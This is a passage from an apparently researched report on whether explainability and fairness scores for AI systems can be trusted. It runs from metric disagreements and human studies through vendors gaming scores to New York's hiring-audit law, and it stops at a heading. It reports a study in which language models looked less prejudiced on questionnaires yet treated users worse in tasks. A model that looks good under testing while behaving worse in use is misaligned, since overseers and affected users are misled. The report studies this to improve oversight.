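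Two faithfulness metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the others at all. Monotonicity could only be 0 or 1, and was nearly always 0. Infidelity, in a version that adds random noise to the inputs, gave almost the same score to 11 of the 13 methods. The lack of correlation clearly came from the metrics themselves, because a score that barely varies can't correlate with the others. The team therefore judged both unsuitable for this use.

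The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tomsett and colleagues compared scores for individual images, which are strongly affected by chance and the peculiarities of each image. Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings of methods after averaging over many documents, which removes much of that variation. Several formulas may therefore rank the same method highest on average and still give conflicting scores to one customer's explanation. The newer study offers some reassurance to a risk officer choosing explanation software, but much less to a complaints handler, who has to judge individual explanations.

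Some of the agreement may also be a method effect. The metrics that replaced parts of a document all used the same replacement values and grouped the words and image patches in the same way. If those replacements produced documents unlike anything in the training data, all of these metrics would be wrong together. Explanation methods that needed these settings used the same ones. Occlusion, which covers parts of a document and measures how the output changes, scored best overall. Most of the faithfulness metrics do something very similar, so occlusion may have had an advantage.

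### Two ways of estimating the same SHAP values

Two methods of estimating SHAP values should give similar results, unlike formulas such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are meant to calculate different things. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) compares two such methods on a neural network that detects fraudulent payments. DeepExplainer uses the network's internal structure to speed up the estimate, while KernelExplainer runs the network on many altered inputs. On 200 transactions, their rankings of the inputs correlated at 0.49.

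A correlation is not a percentage of agreement, so this correlation does not show that the estimators agreed on about half of the rankings, as Uddin and Aziz conclude. Their reliability results are more informative. They ran DeepExplainer on 30 different samples of 200 transactions and measured how well the 30 rankings matched, which gave 0.4962 on a scale from 0 to 1. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between pairs of rankings. DeepExplainer's rankings therefore matched KernelExplainer's about as well as they matched each other across samples.

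If 0.48 is DeepExplainer's reliability and KernelExplainer has no random error, the corrected correlation is 0.49 / √0.48, or about 0.71. If KernelExplainer is only as reliable as DeepExplainer, the corrected correlation is about 1. These corrections may be too large, because the 30 samples contained different transactions, while both estimators explained the same 200 transactions in the direct comparison. Still, unreliability could account for much of the disagreement between the two estimators.

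The bank can't treat the two estimators as interchangeable, whatever the cause. A dashboard that lists only "SHAP" omits the choice of estimator, which could change the main reason given for a decision. The same study found an average correlation of about 0.99 between samples for a different kind of model, based on decision trees, using an estimator designed for such models. The problem therefore lies in particular combinations of model and estimator, not in SHAP in general.

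### Bad instruments or several properties

When two tests of the same property don't agree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations: neither test works, one of them measures something else, or the supposed property is not a single thing. They add that the last possibility can lead researchers to improve the concept instead of abandoning the test.

Each explanation fits some of the evidence. Monotonicity did not work on documents because it hardly varied. BBQ accuracy largely measures something other than bias. Desai and colleagues suspect that bias is several things, and they are probably right. Faithfulness formulas give partly different results because they make different comparisons. But people can excuse any failure by saying that the scores measure different properties. For example, a vendor whose bias score matches no other score could always say that it measures a special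 kind of bias.

It makes sense to correct for reliability first, since noise alone may explain the disagreement. If the disagreement remains, researchers can define the property more narrowly and test it in several formats. For example, the bank could write multiple-choice and written-reply tests of whether a chatbot assumes that women earn less. If these tests disagree, the breadth of the word "bias" is unlikely to be the reason. If they agree with each other but not with tests of other stereotypes, the bank has found a narrower property that it can measure.

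Correlations alone may still leave room for doubt, because general ability and training history affect many scores at once. A more decisive test is to change one property on purpose and see which scores move. Suppose test A is meant to measure stereotyping and test B whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect. The two scores don't correlate. Engineers could train three altered versions of the same chatbot, each with one new fault:

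| New fault | If both tests work and the properties differ | If test A really measures reasoning | If neither test works |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stereotyped answers | Only A gets worse | Neither changes much | No consistent change |
| Worse advice for one dialect | Only B gets worse | Only B gets worse | No consistent change |
| Weaker reasoning | Neither changes much | Only A gets worse | No consistent change |

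Training a chatbot to give stereotyped answers might also damage its reasoning, so the engineers would have to check that each version had only the intended fault. A test that misses a planted fault is probably no good. But planted faults may be cruder than those that arise in ordinary training, so a test that finds them might still miss subtler ones.

The bank can test explanation scores on simple models whose rules it knows, such as the earlier one that approves anyone with a guarantor or a steady job. If an applicant has both, an explanation that names only the guarantor should score high on sufficiency and low on comprehensiveness, so software that reports this difference is working correctly. If the two scores differ in some other way, the software or its replacement values are at fault.

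The bank should also score some explanations that ignore the model, as Tomsett and colleagues did with their edge detector. One such explanation might score well by luck, since a network may rely on edges. But if these explanations regularly outscore ones that use the model, the vendor can't defend the score by saying that faithfulness has several meanings, because an explanation that ignores the model shouldn't score higher under any of them.

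## Testing whether scores predict what overseers need to know

The bank's risk officer wants to know whether reviewers catch more faults when an explanation score is high. Two explanation scores could agree perfectly and still be of no use to her, so a test has to measure the faults reviewers catch. Those faults are the criterion for judging the score, as a psychiatric diagnosis is for the PHQ-9.

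### Choosing a criterion

The best criteria are outcomes that an overseer would care about even if the score did not exist, but each can mislead.

| Criterion | What it would show at the bank | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catching errors | Whether people shown the explanations notice a model that relies on ethnicity | Reviewers may try harder in an experiment than with a queue of real cases |
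| Investigators finding discrimination | Whether models with bad fairness scores wrongly refuse more reliable payers from one group | Investigators find more where they look more |
| Harm after release | Whether low scores lead to more refusals that the bank has to reverse | Many people never appeal against a wrong refusal |

The problem with investigations is worst when the score decides who gets investigated. Suppose a supervisor of 100 banks inspects the ten with the lowest fairness scores and finds discrimination at four of them. The score would appear to work even if 40% of all banks discriminated regardless of score, because every known case would be at a low-scoring bank. To test the score, she would also have to inspect some randomly chosen high-scoring banks.

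### Why satisfaction and confidence are poor substitutes

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation satisfied them, but *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows what this can miss. The researchers recruited people online who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles on two tactics. When someone chose a wrong move, the software recommended the right one. One group also got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got none. Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help.

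The puzzle score rewarded speed and few mistakes. Test scores averaged 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. For someone who made only the two correct moves, 0.129 would mean finishing in about 30 seconds and 0.102 in about 48. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between useful explanations and none was not.

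In the survey afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the software, or in how well they thought the software explained its moves. A vendor relying on the survey would have concluded that the empty explanations were as good as the useful ones. Practice scores would have misled the vendor too, because the group with empty explanations did best while it still had the software's help.

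The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality. The data do not show that, since neither kind of explanation raised satisfaction above that of the group given none. The experiment is also limited as evidence about software, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and discarded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. It shows that satisfaction scores can fail to reflect a difference in usefulness, but not how often this happens with SHAP or LIME.

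Trust scores have a similar weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people checked a language model's written reasoning, some of which contained planted errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed were less likely to notice errors. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

Omissions were harder to notice than contradictions or invented facts. The odds that someone would report an error rose about 13-fold when the reasoning contradicted itself, but less than fourfold when it left something out. An explanation that conceals a model's reliance on ethnicity leaves something out, so the bank should not expect it to lower its reviewers' trust.

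### How correct an explanation has to be

Faithfulness scores matter to an overseer only if people understand a model better when its explanations are more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling how accurate the explanations were, so it did not have to rely on a formula to measure their accuracy.

The researchers showed 200 people graphs of a wandering line and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. There was no real AI, and the correct answer depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or valley. The rest of the line had random ups and downs of about the same size. A heatmap was meant to highlight the stretch that mattered. Some people saw it in the right place, while others saw it shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting was correct. Each person practised on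 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Random guessing would get about 50% right.

| Highlighting in the right place | People | Average accuracy on the test | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points between 100% and 70% correctness (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). Below 70%, accuracy had little further to fall, and the team could rule out another drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Improving faithfulness may therefore help readers a lot in one part of the scale and hardly at all in another. These percentages don't correspond to the bank's 0.78, which comes from a different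 kind of measurement.

Correct explanations were not enough by themselves. With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, but many of the others did little better than guessing. Nine of those 23 described the wrong rule, and two described none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or they may have struggled to put a visual pattern into words.

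The published averages and standard deviations imply that correctness accounted for about 13% of the variation in people's accuracy, a correlation of about 0.36. A real faithfulness score would probably predict accuracy less well, because it only estimates correctness. If the score correlated at 0.5 with true correctness and was otherwise unrelated to people's accuracy, its correlation with their accuracy would be about 0.18 (0.5 × 0.36).

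People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations had worked. When the highlighting was perfect, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When it was 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone could predict the AI's answers. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the highlighting was perfect, but mostly not at all when it was imperfect, so a survey would have been least informative where the explanations were worst.

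The experiment has two important limits for overseers. The imaginary AI never made a mistake, so people had no errors to catch. Every group also got a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the less accurate heatmaps distracted people or just didn't help.

### More confidence without more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* comes closer to working conditions. It asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to judge whether cases from five datasets were risky. The datasets included German Credit and real card payments. In 3,735 reviews, people saw the model's risk score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The results do not favor explanation software, so they are probably not due to any commercial interest.

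The eight versions differ in the values that the software fills in for absent inputs. For accuracy and confidence, the odds ratios in the table are relative to no explanation, and for clarity, they are relative to the average explanation. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| What replaces an absent input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
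| Any value in the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from a real case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values taken separately from different real cases | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case that gets a different result | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

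No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Confidence rose most with average values, similar cases and altered cases. The largest increase was an odds ratio of 1.58. If reviewers felt strongly confident in 30% of decisions without an explanation, that would raise the share to about 40%.

The study found no evidence that explanations improved accuracy, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. If reviewers without explanations were right 80% of the time, the 95% interval for the version with the best estimate would run from about 76% to 87%. The top of that range is a gain of seven points, which a bank would be glad to have.

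The team warns that the extra confidence could lead to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine when it is wrong. The warning is sensible, but neither confidence nor overall accuracy measures that tendency directly. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A reviewer who always accepts its output will be right 80 times. So will a reviewer who accepts 70 of the 80 correct outputs and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, even though this reviewer catches half of the model's errors and the first catches none. A criterion for oversight should therefore report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong.

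The study also compared computed properties of the explanations with people's reactions. Using zero gave the best result on a deletion test of faithfulness, but people found those explanations the most confusing. None of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. This undercuts a vendor's claim that a high faithfulness score means customers will find the explanations clear. It does not show that the scores fail to predict good decisions, because clarity and confidence are not measures of decision quality.

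### Explanations that helped people

Other experiments did find benefits. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 members of the public a photograph and an image classifier's label for it, and asked whether the label was right. Everyone also saw the classifier's confidence, and most saw either a heatmap or three similar photographs from its training data.

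With ordinary photographs of many kinds of object, a rule of accepting the classifier's labels above a certain confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence figure were right 84.79% of the time, and adding an explanation raised this to as much as 88.77%. One of the explanations that helped was a heatmap that ignored the classifier and highlighted the most prominent object in the picture, so some of the benefit may have come from showing people where to look rather than how the classifier worked.

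The results differed for dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart. The simple rule was right 81.14% of the time, while people with heatmaps or only the confidence figure did worse, with accuracy as low as 76.45%. People shown similar photographs were right 82.88% of the time. When the researchers altered dog pictures to fool the classifier, explanations tended to make people accept its wrong labels. Explanations seem to help most when people know enough about the subject to check them.

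Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier studies on other kinds of data, in which explanations helped people detect fake reviews, judge the tone of film reviews and predict dangerously low blood oxygen from medical records. But one of these studies found that people improved because they accepted the AI's answers more often, whether or not the answers were right. That raises accuracy when the AI is better than the person, but it also means people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

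Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran an experiment closer to the bank's problem when they introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

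This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a planted fault. But the experiment didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the students would have become suspicious of that too. Snow is also easy to recognise in a highlighted picture, but it would be harder to notice that a postcode was standing in for ethnicity, because it would look like any other postcode.

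Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations helped people notice bias when the model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used another input that stood in for it. Explanations also tended to make people's decisions agree more with the model's biases. Telling people about the bias and the connection between the inputs helped with this indirect bias. The bank's claim covers both ethnicity and close stand-ins for it, so besides seeing the explanations, its reviewers would probably need to know which inputs are closely related to ethnicity.

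### Whether higher-scoring explanations help more

If only some explanations help people, a good score should identify them. Nguyen and colleagues tested three scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a box people drew around the object. Across two kinds of heatmap and two sets of photographs, the scores' correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, so each score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

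These scores depend on where people think the object is, not on what the classifier used, so the result does not discredit faithfulness formulas in general. The comparison also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it could show whether people accepted correct labels but not whether a better heatmap helped them catch wrong ones.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have produced another result. Each of 167 people rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The team then compared the average ratings with seven computed metrics, including how many inputs the explanation changed and by how much.

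Only one of the seven metrics correlated significantly with overall ratings across all 85 explanations, and the correlation was modest, at 0.307. This metric measures how much closer the altered case is to known examples of its new class than to those of any other class. Its developers call it a trust score, but it is unrelated to the trust ratings on dashboards. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

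The pattern also changed with the subject. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with some ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64, which the team interprets as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there were none. These directions should be read with caution because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the team did not reverse it, a positive correlation would mean that people liked explanations less when they scored higher on the metric.

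Combining the metrics did not help much. The team tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model. In the example it reports in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination accounted for 33% of the variation and the average one for about 7%. The best of 127 combinations tested on 25 explanations will look good partly by luck. With 25 or 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, but that is enough to rule out any of these metrics as a close substitute for asking people. However, the chess experiment showed that people's ratings are a poor guide to how well they perform.

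### Questionnaires and the behaviour of language models

For fairness, the corresponding test is whether a score predicts how a system treats people. Some researchers give language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure prejudice in humans. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 models' answers to established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks.

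To measure racial bias, the researchers told each model that the user was moving to one of ten American cities and wanted somewhere to live. The messages differed only in whether the user was white or Black. They then compared the recommended neighbourhoods on an index of income, employment and similar indicators. To measure sexism, they had the models write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women and compared how often stereotyped words appeared.

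Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour for both sexism and racism. Models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worse, so choosing a bank's chatbot by its questionnaire score might have given a worse result than choosing at random.

The two questionnaires did correlate with each other (0.47), much as they do in people, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.78. Their shared format could also produce this correlation, since both ask for reactions to openly prejudiced statements. Jung and colleagues suggest that questions like these trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

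The housing result is the more convincing of the two. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap in favour of white users grew steadily with model size, from 0.86 for the smallest to 3.21 for the largest. Part of this may reflect knowledge, since a model can't steer people towards richer neighbourhoods unless it knows which ones are richer. Perhaps for that reason, the smallest model in the study had a gap of almost zero. But a Black user who gets worse recommendations suffers the same harm whatever the cause, so the gap is still a useful criterion.

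The measure of sexism is flawed because its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praised "her cooking" would get a point for stereotyped language that an otherwise identical letter praising "his cooking" would not, so the two could appear to show bias. All 16 models had similar results, between 1.42 and 1.75 where 1 means no difference, and some of the variation among them may come from how often they used pronouns.

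The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and each questionnaire had only one matching task, so newer models and other tasks could give different results. But a low questionnaire score is not enough to show that a model behaves fairly without a check of its behaviour.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam provided a rare public test of whether fairness checks before release predict fairness in use. In 2021 the city began work on Smart Check, a system to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look for possible fraud. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the system learned from past cases and used 15 pieces of data about each application, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city analysed it for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

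Few organisations would take more care than the city did. It spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, audited the system extensively and asked welfare recipients for their views, according to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

After tests revealed bias, the city revised the model and tried it on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. In its summary of the 2025 investigation, the Rainforest Journalism Fund uses the case to ask whether such a system can ever be fair.

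The case supports the narrower conclusion that revising a model until its test results improve does not guarantee that it will treat new applicants fairly. New applicants may differ from past ones, and correcting for one characteristic can create or leave a gap on another. Records of past cases also reflect which applications officials chose to investigate, so a test based on them can count officials' old habits as correct.

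Chance can contribute as well. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20% of both women and men, and a pilot includes 400 of each whose applications are in order. Random variation could still easily produce a gap of five percentage points in either direction. An overseer who compares a test with a pilot therefore needs an interval for each result. Even then, one city provides only one comparison, which can't show how well fairness scores predict live results in general.

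Amsterdam did get one important thing right by judging the new way of working by its live results and treating the earlier tests as a forecast. The city said in its register that it would use the pilot to decide whether the change was better for citizens, and it acted when the forecast proved wrong.

### The study that would test the bank's score

None of these experiments tests the claim that reviewers will identify models that rely on ethnicity when the explanations score 0.75 or higher. A study to test it is feasible, but it would need 200 people for the real explanations alone, as many as Baer and colleagues recruited in total. The participants would also have to be loan reviewers rather than members of the public.

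Engineers would build 200 loan models with similar accuracy. Fifty would use ethnicity directly, 50 would use a close stand-in such as postcode, and 100 would use neither. The engineers would assign explanation methods at random, so that no method had an unusual share of faulty models. Two hundred reviewers would each judge 20 models, giving 20 judgements per model. Other groups would see the same models with empty explanations or none, to show whether the real explanations helped.

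Someone who did not know which models were faulty would calculate the explanation scores before the reviews began, using settings fixed in advance. Otherwise, people could adjust the formula until the scores matched the results.

For each faulty model, the criterion would be the share of its reviewers who said that it relied on ethnicity or a stand-in for it. Reviews of the sound models would show how often reviewers raised false alarms. Reviewers could also rate their confidence and satisfaction, but only to see whether those ratings were misleading.

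With 20 judgements per model, the measured detection rates would contain some random error. If the true rates averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured rates would have a reliability of about 0.7, and even a perfect score could correlate with them at no more than about 0.84.

There is no official threshold for success, but we can work out what a given correlation would mean for the risk officer. The figures below assume that the scores and the detection rates both follow a bell curve.

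| Correlation between score and detection rate | Chance that an explanation with an above-average score is also above average at helping reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.22, the highest that Nguyen and colleagues found | 57% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.5 would reasonably support using the score to decide which models to examine first. Across 100 faulty models, its 95% interval would run from 0.34 to 0.63, so it would be clearly stronger than the correlations in the earlier studies. It would not justify releasing a model on the score alone, because the score would rank two models in the wrong order a third of the time. A correlation near zero would count strongly against the score, since the interval would exclude anything much above 0.2.

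The bank would also have to test its cut-off, because a score can correlate well overall and still fail at 0.75. Suppose it counts a faulty model as caught when most of the model's reviewers identify it. To be 95% confident of catching more than 90% of such models, reviewers would need to catch all of 29 faulty models that scored above the cut-off. If they missed one, the bank would need to test at least 46 models. It should report the models that used postcode separately, since reviewers are most likely to miss those.

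A test of fairness scores would take longer, because the scores have to be compared with what later happens to applicants. Lenders would record each model's fairness score before release, then approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would normally refuse. A year or more later, they could estimate how many reliable payers each model would have turned away in each group, and compare the differences between groups with the original scores. One bank has too few models for this, but a financial supervisor could collect results from many banks.

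## Testing whether a score survives pressure to raise it

Suppose the imaginary bank runs its study and finds that higher explainability scores help reviewers catch models that rely on ethnicity. The risk officer then makes 0.75 the pass mark, and vendors whose models score lower start losing contracts. Unlike the engineers in the study, the vendors have a reason to care how their models score, so the bank can't assume that higher scores will still help reviewers catch these models.

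In the earlier example, raters give higher marks to longer explanations. While nothing depends on the score, good and bad explanations are about equally likely to be long, so length only adds noise. Once a contract depends on the score, a vendor may find it easier to write more than to explain the model better, and the vendors with the worst explanations have the most to gain from doing so. Scores rise but reviewers catch no more faults, and the correlation between scores and the number of faults caught falls.

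A score's results can become misleading while its formula stays sound. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, cites research that found official air pollution measurements were biased when local politicians had a say in where the monitors went. Each monitor might still have measured the air around it correctly. Anyone judging a score therefore needs to know what the people reporting it were free to choose.

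### How choice alone raises a score

Suppose an unfair system has a 20% chance of passing any one fairness test. If the vendor runs five independent tests and reports the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten tests it is 89%, even though the system is no fairer and every test worked as designed.

The risk officer also learns much less from a pass if it is the best result of five tests. Suppose half of all systems are unfair, and a fair one passes any single test 90% of the time. If a system passes one test that she chose beforehand, the chance that it is unfair drops from 50% to 18%. If its best result out of five tests is a pass, the chance drops only to 40%.

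Real tests are rarely independent, because they use the same model, often the same applicants, and similar formulas. A system that gets a lucky sample of applicants may score well on all five. The table shows how much this matters if the scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests is equally correlated.

| Correlation between tests | Chance that the unfair system passes at least one of five |
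|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 1 | 20% |

Even when the tests have a correlation of 0.8, choosing the best result nearly doubles the unfair system's chances. Desai and colleagues found many correlations near zero among bias benchmarks, so a vendor who chooses among those benchmarks can improve its result almost as much as if the tests were independent.

An assessor who knew that the vendor had run five independent tests could compensate by making each one harder. If an unfair system had a 4.4% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of the five would be back to 20%. But harder tests also fail more fair systems, and a dashboard doesn't usually show how many tests the vendor ran.

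Repeating a single test and keeping the best result has the same effect. Suppose a vendor's explanations have a true score of 0.70, and random error typically moves the measured score by 0.05 either way. One run reaches the pass mark of 0.75 about 16% of the time. The best of ten runs reaches it 82% of the time and averages 0.78, matching the figure on the bank's dashboard.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) showed how large the effect can be on lending data. They trained four kinds of model to narrow the gap between men and women in favourable predictions, using ten random splits of Boston mortgage records into training and test data. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of the others. On one split, its gap was only 6.7 points, which made it look like the fairest of the four. Its accuracy on that split was almost the same as its average,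 so nothing else in the results would have made a reader doubt it.

They got an even smaller gap on German Credit, where logistic regression's gap averaged 9.2 points but was just 0.8 on one division. The four averages were within about a point of each other, so a bank that chose this model would have been little worse off, but it would have been wrong to believe that the gap was almost zero.

Even an honest developer would report 6.7 points after testing only once, on the lucky division. Just four yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave out applicants with incomplete records, produce 16 possible scores. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) calculated fairness scores for every combination of such decisions in a case study on predicting public health care coverage, and found that the decisions about evaluation alone could give the same model vastly different scores.

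### Training towards a better-looking explanation

A vendor can also change the model itself until its explanations score better. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines how training a model with its explanations in mind affects other scores. The study used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. One network learned only to name the type of tumour. Another was also rewarded during training for consistent heatmaps, so that flipping a scan would flip its heatmap too.

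| Score | Ordinary training | Training that included heatmaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans where the hottest point is inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Better |
| Share of the heat that is inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Better |
| Insertion, a faithfulness score (high is best) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Better |
| Deletion, a faithfulness score (low is best) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Worse |
| Removal of whole regions, a faithfulness score (high is best) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Same |

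A hospital that approved models by the position of the heat on their heat maps would have seen a clear improvement, but the three faithfulness scores did not consistently improve. The team tested each network on five groups of patients, and the faithfulness scores varied more between groups than between the two kinds of training, so faithfulness may not have changed.

Better placement could even make an explanation less accurate. Earlier research showed that a model can predict the type of tumour in these scans from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a network does this, a heatmap that stays inside the tumour leaves out some of what the network used. For tumours of the pituitary gland, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, although the heatmap's hottest point was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Akter and colleagues note that this does not prove the networks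 relied on anything other than the tumour.

The experiment only partly tests what pressure does to a score. The training rewarded consistency, not placement, and the team never measured consistency. The experiment also used only one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. Showing that pressure had broken the placement score would require evidence that placement tracked faithfulness before the training and stopped doing so afterwards. Assessors can still draw the narrower lesson that a developer who has raised one explanation score has to measure the others before claiming that the explanations are better in general.

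The worst case for an overseer is a reassuring explanation of a discriminatory model. Research that Black and colleagues cite has shown that explanations can look harmless even when a model bases its decisions on a prohibited attribute, so any scores based on those explanations can look harmless too.

### What New York employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools, so the employers being scored also control publication. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students spent up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites in October and November 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job seekers from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both.

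These counts don't give a compliance rate, because the law covers a tool only if it carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. When an employer has no audit on its website, the public can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or doesn't use such a tool at all. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered its emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, overlooks the problem when it describes all 391 as "covered employers".

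Nearly all the published results were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. There are reasons to suspect that employers held back bad results, although the tools could also have been fair. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

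Employers also had a motive to withhold low ratios. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help someone bring a discrimination case. The study estimates that the fines for not publishing come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. The study concludes that its evidence is consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier study, which counted low ratios rather than audits containing them. The reports in that study had about 30 ratios each. If its nine low ratios in 386 were scattered at random, about half of all reports that long would contain at least one. An assessor should therefore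 expect an occasional low ratio in a long report, and should be a little suspicious of a large set of reports without any.

Missing data can also change the ratios substantially. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the ratios left those people out. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120 and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing people, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumes that the missing applicants all come from one group, which is unlikely. When the team assumed that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

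Readers would have learned very little from some audits even with complete data. The rules allow invented test data when an employer doesn't have enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Another auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", and the team found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's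 staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the department received very few complaints and had not checked whether its intake process was catching them.

The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Neither review could therefore catch an employer that had withheld its results. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) The department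 has since gained more staff and a new analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), so it may now be better able to check for violations.

### What an assessor can do

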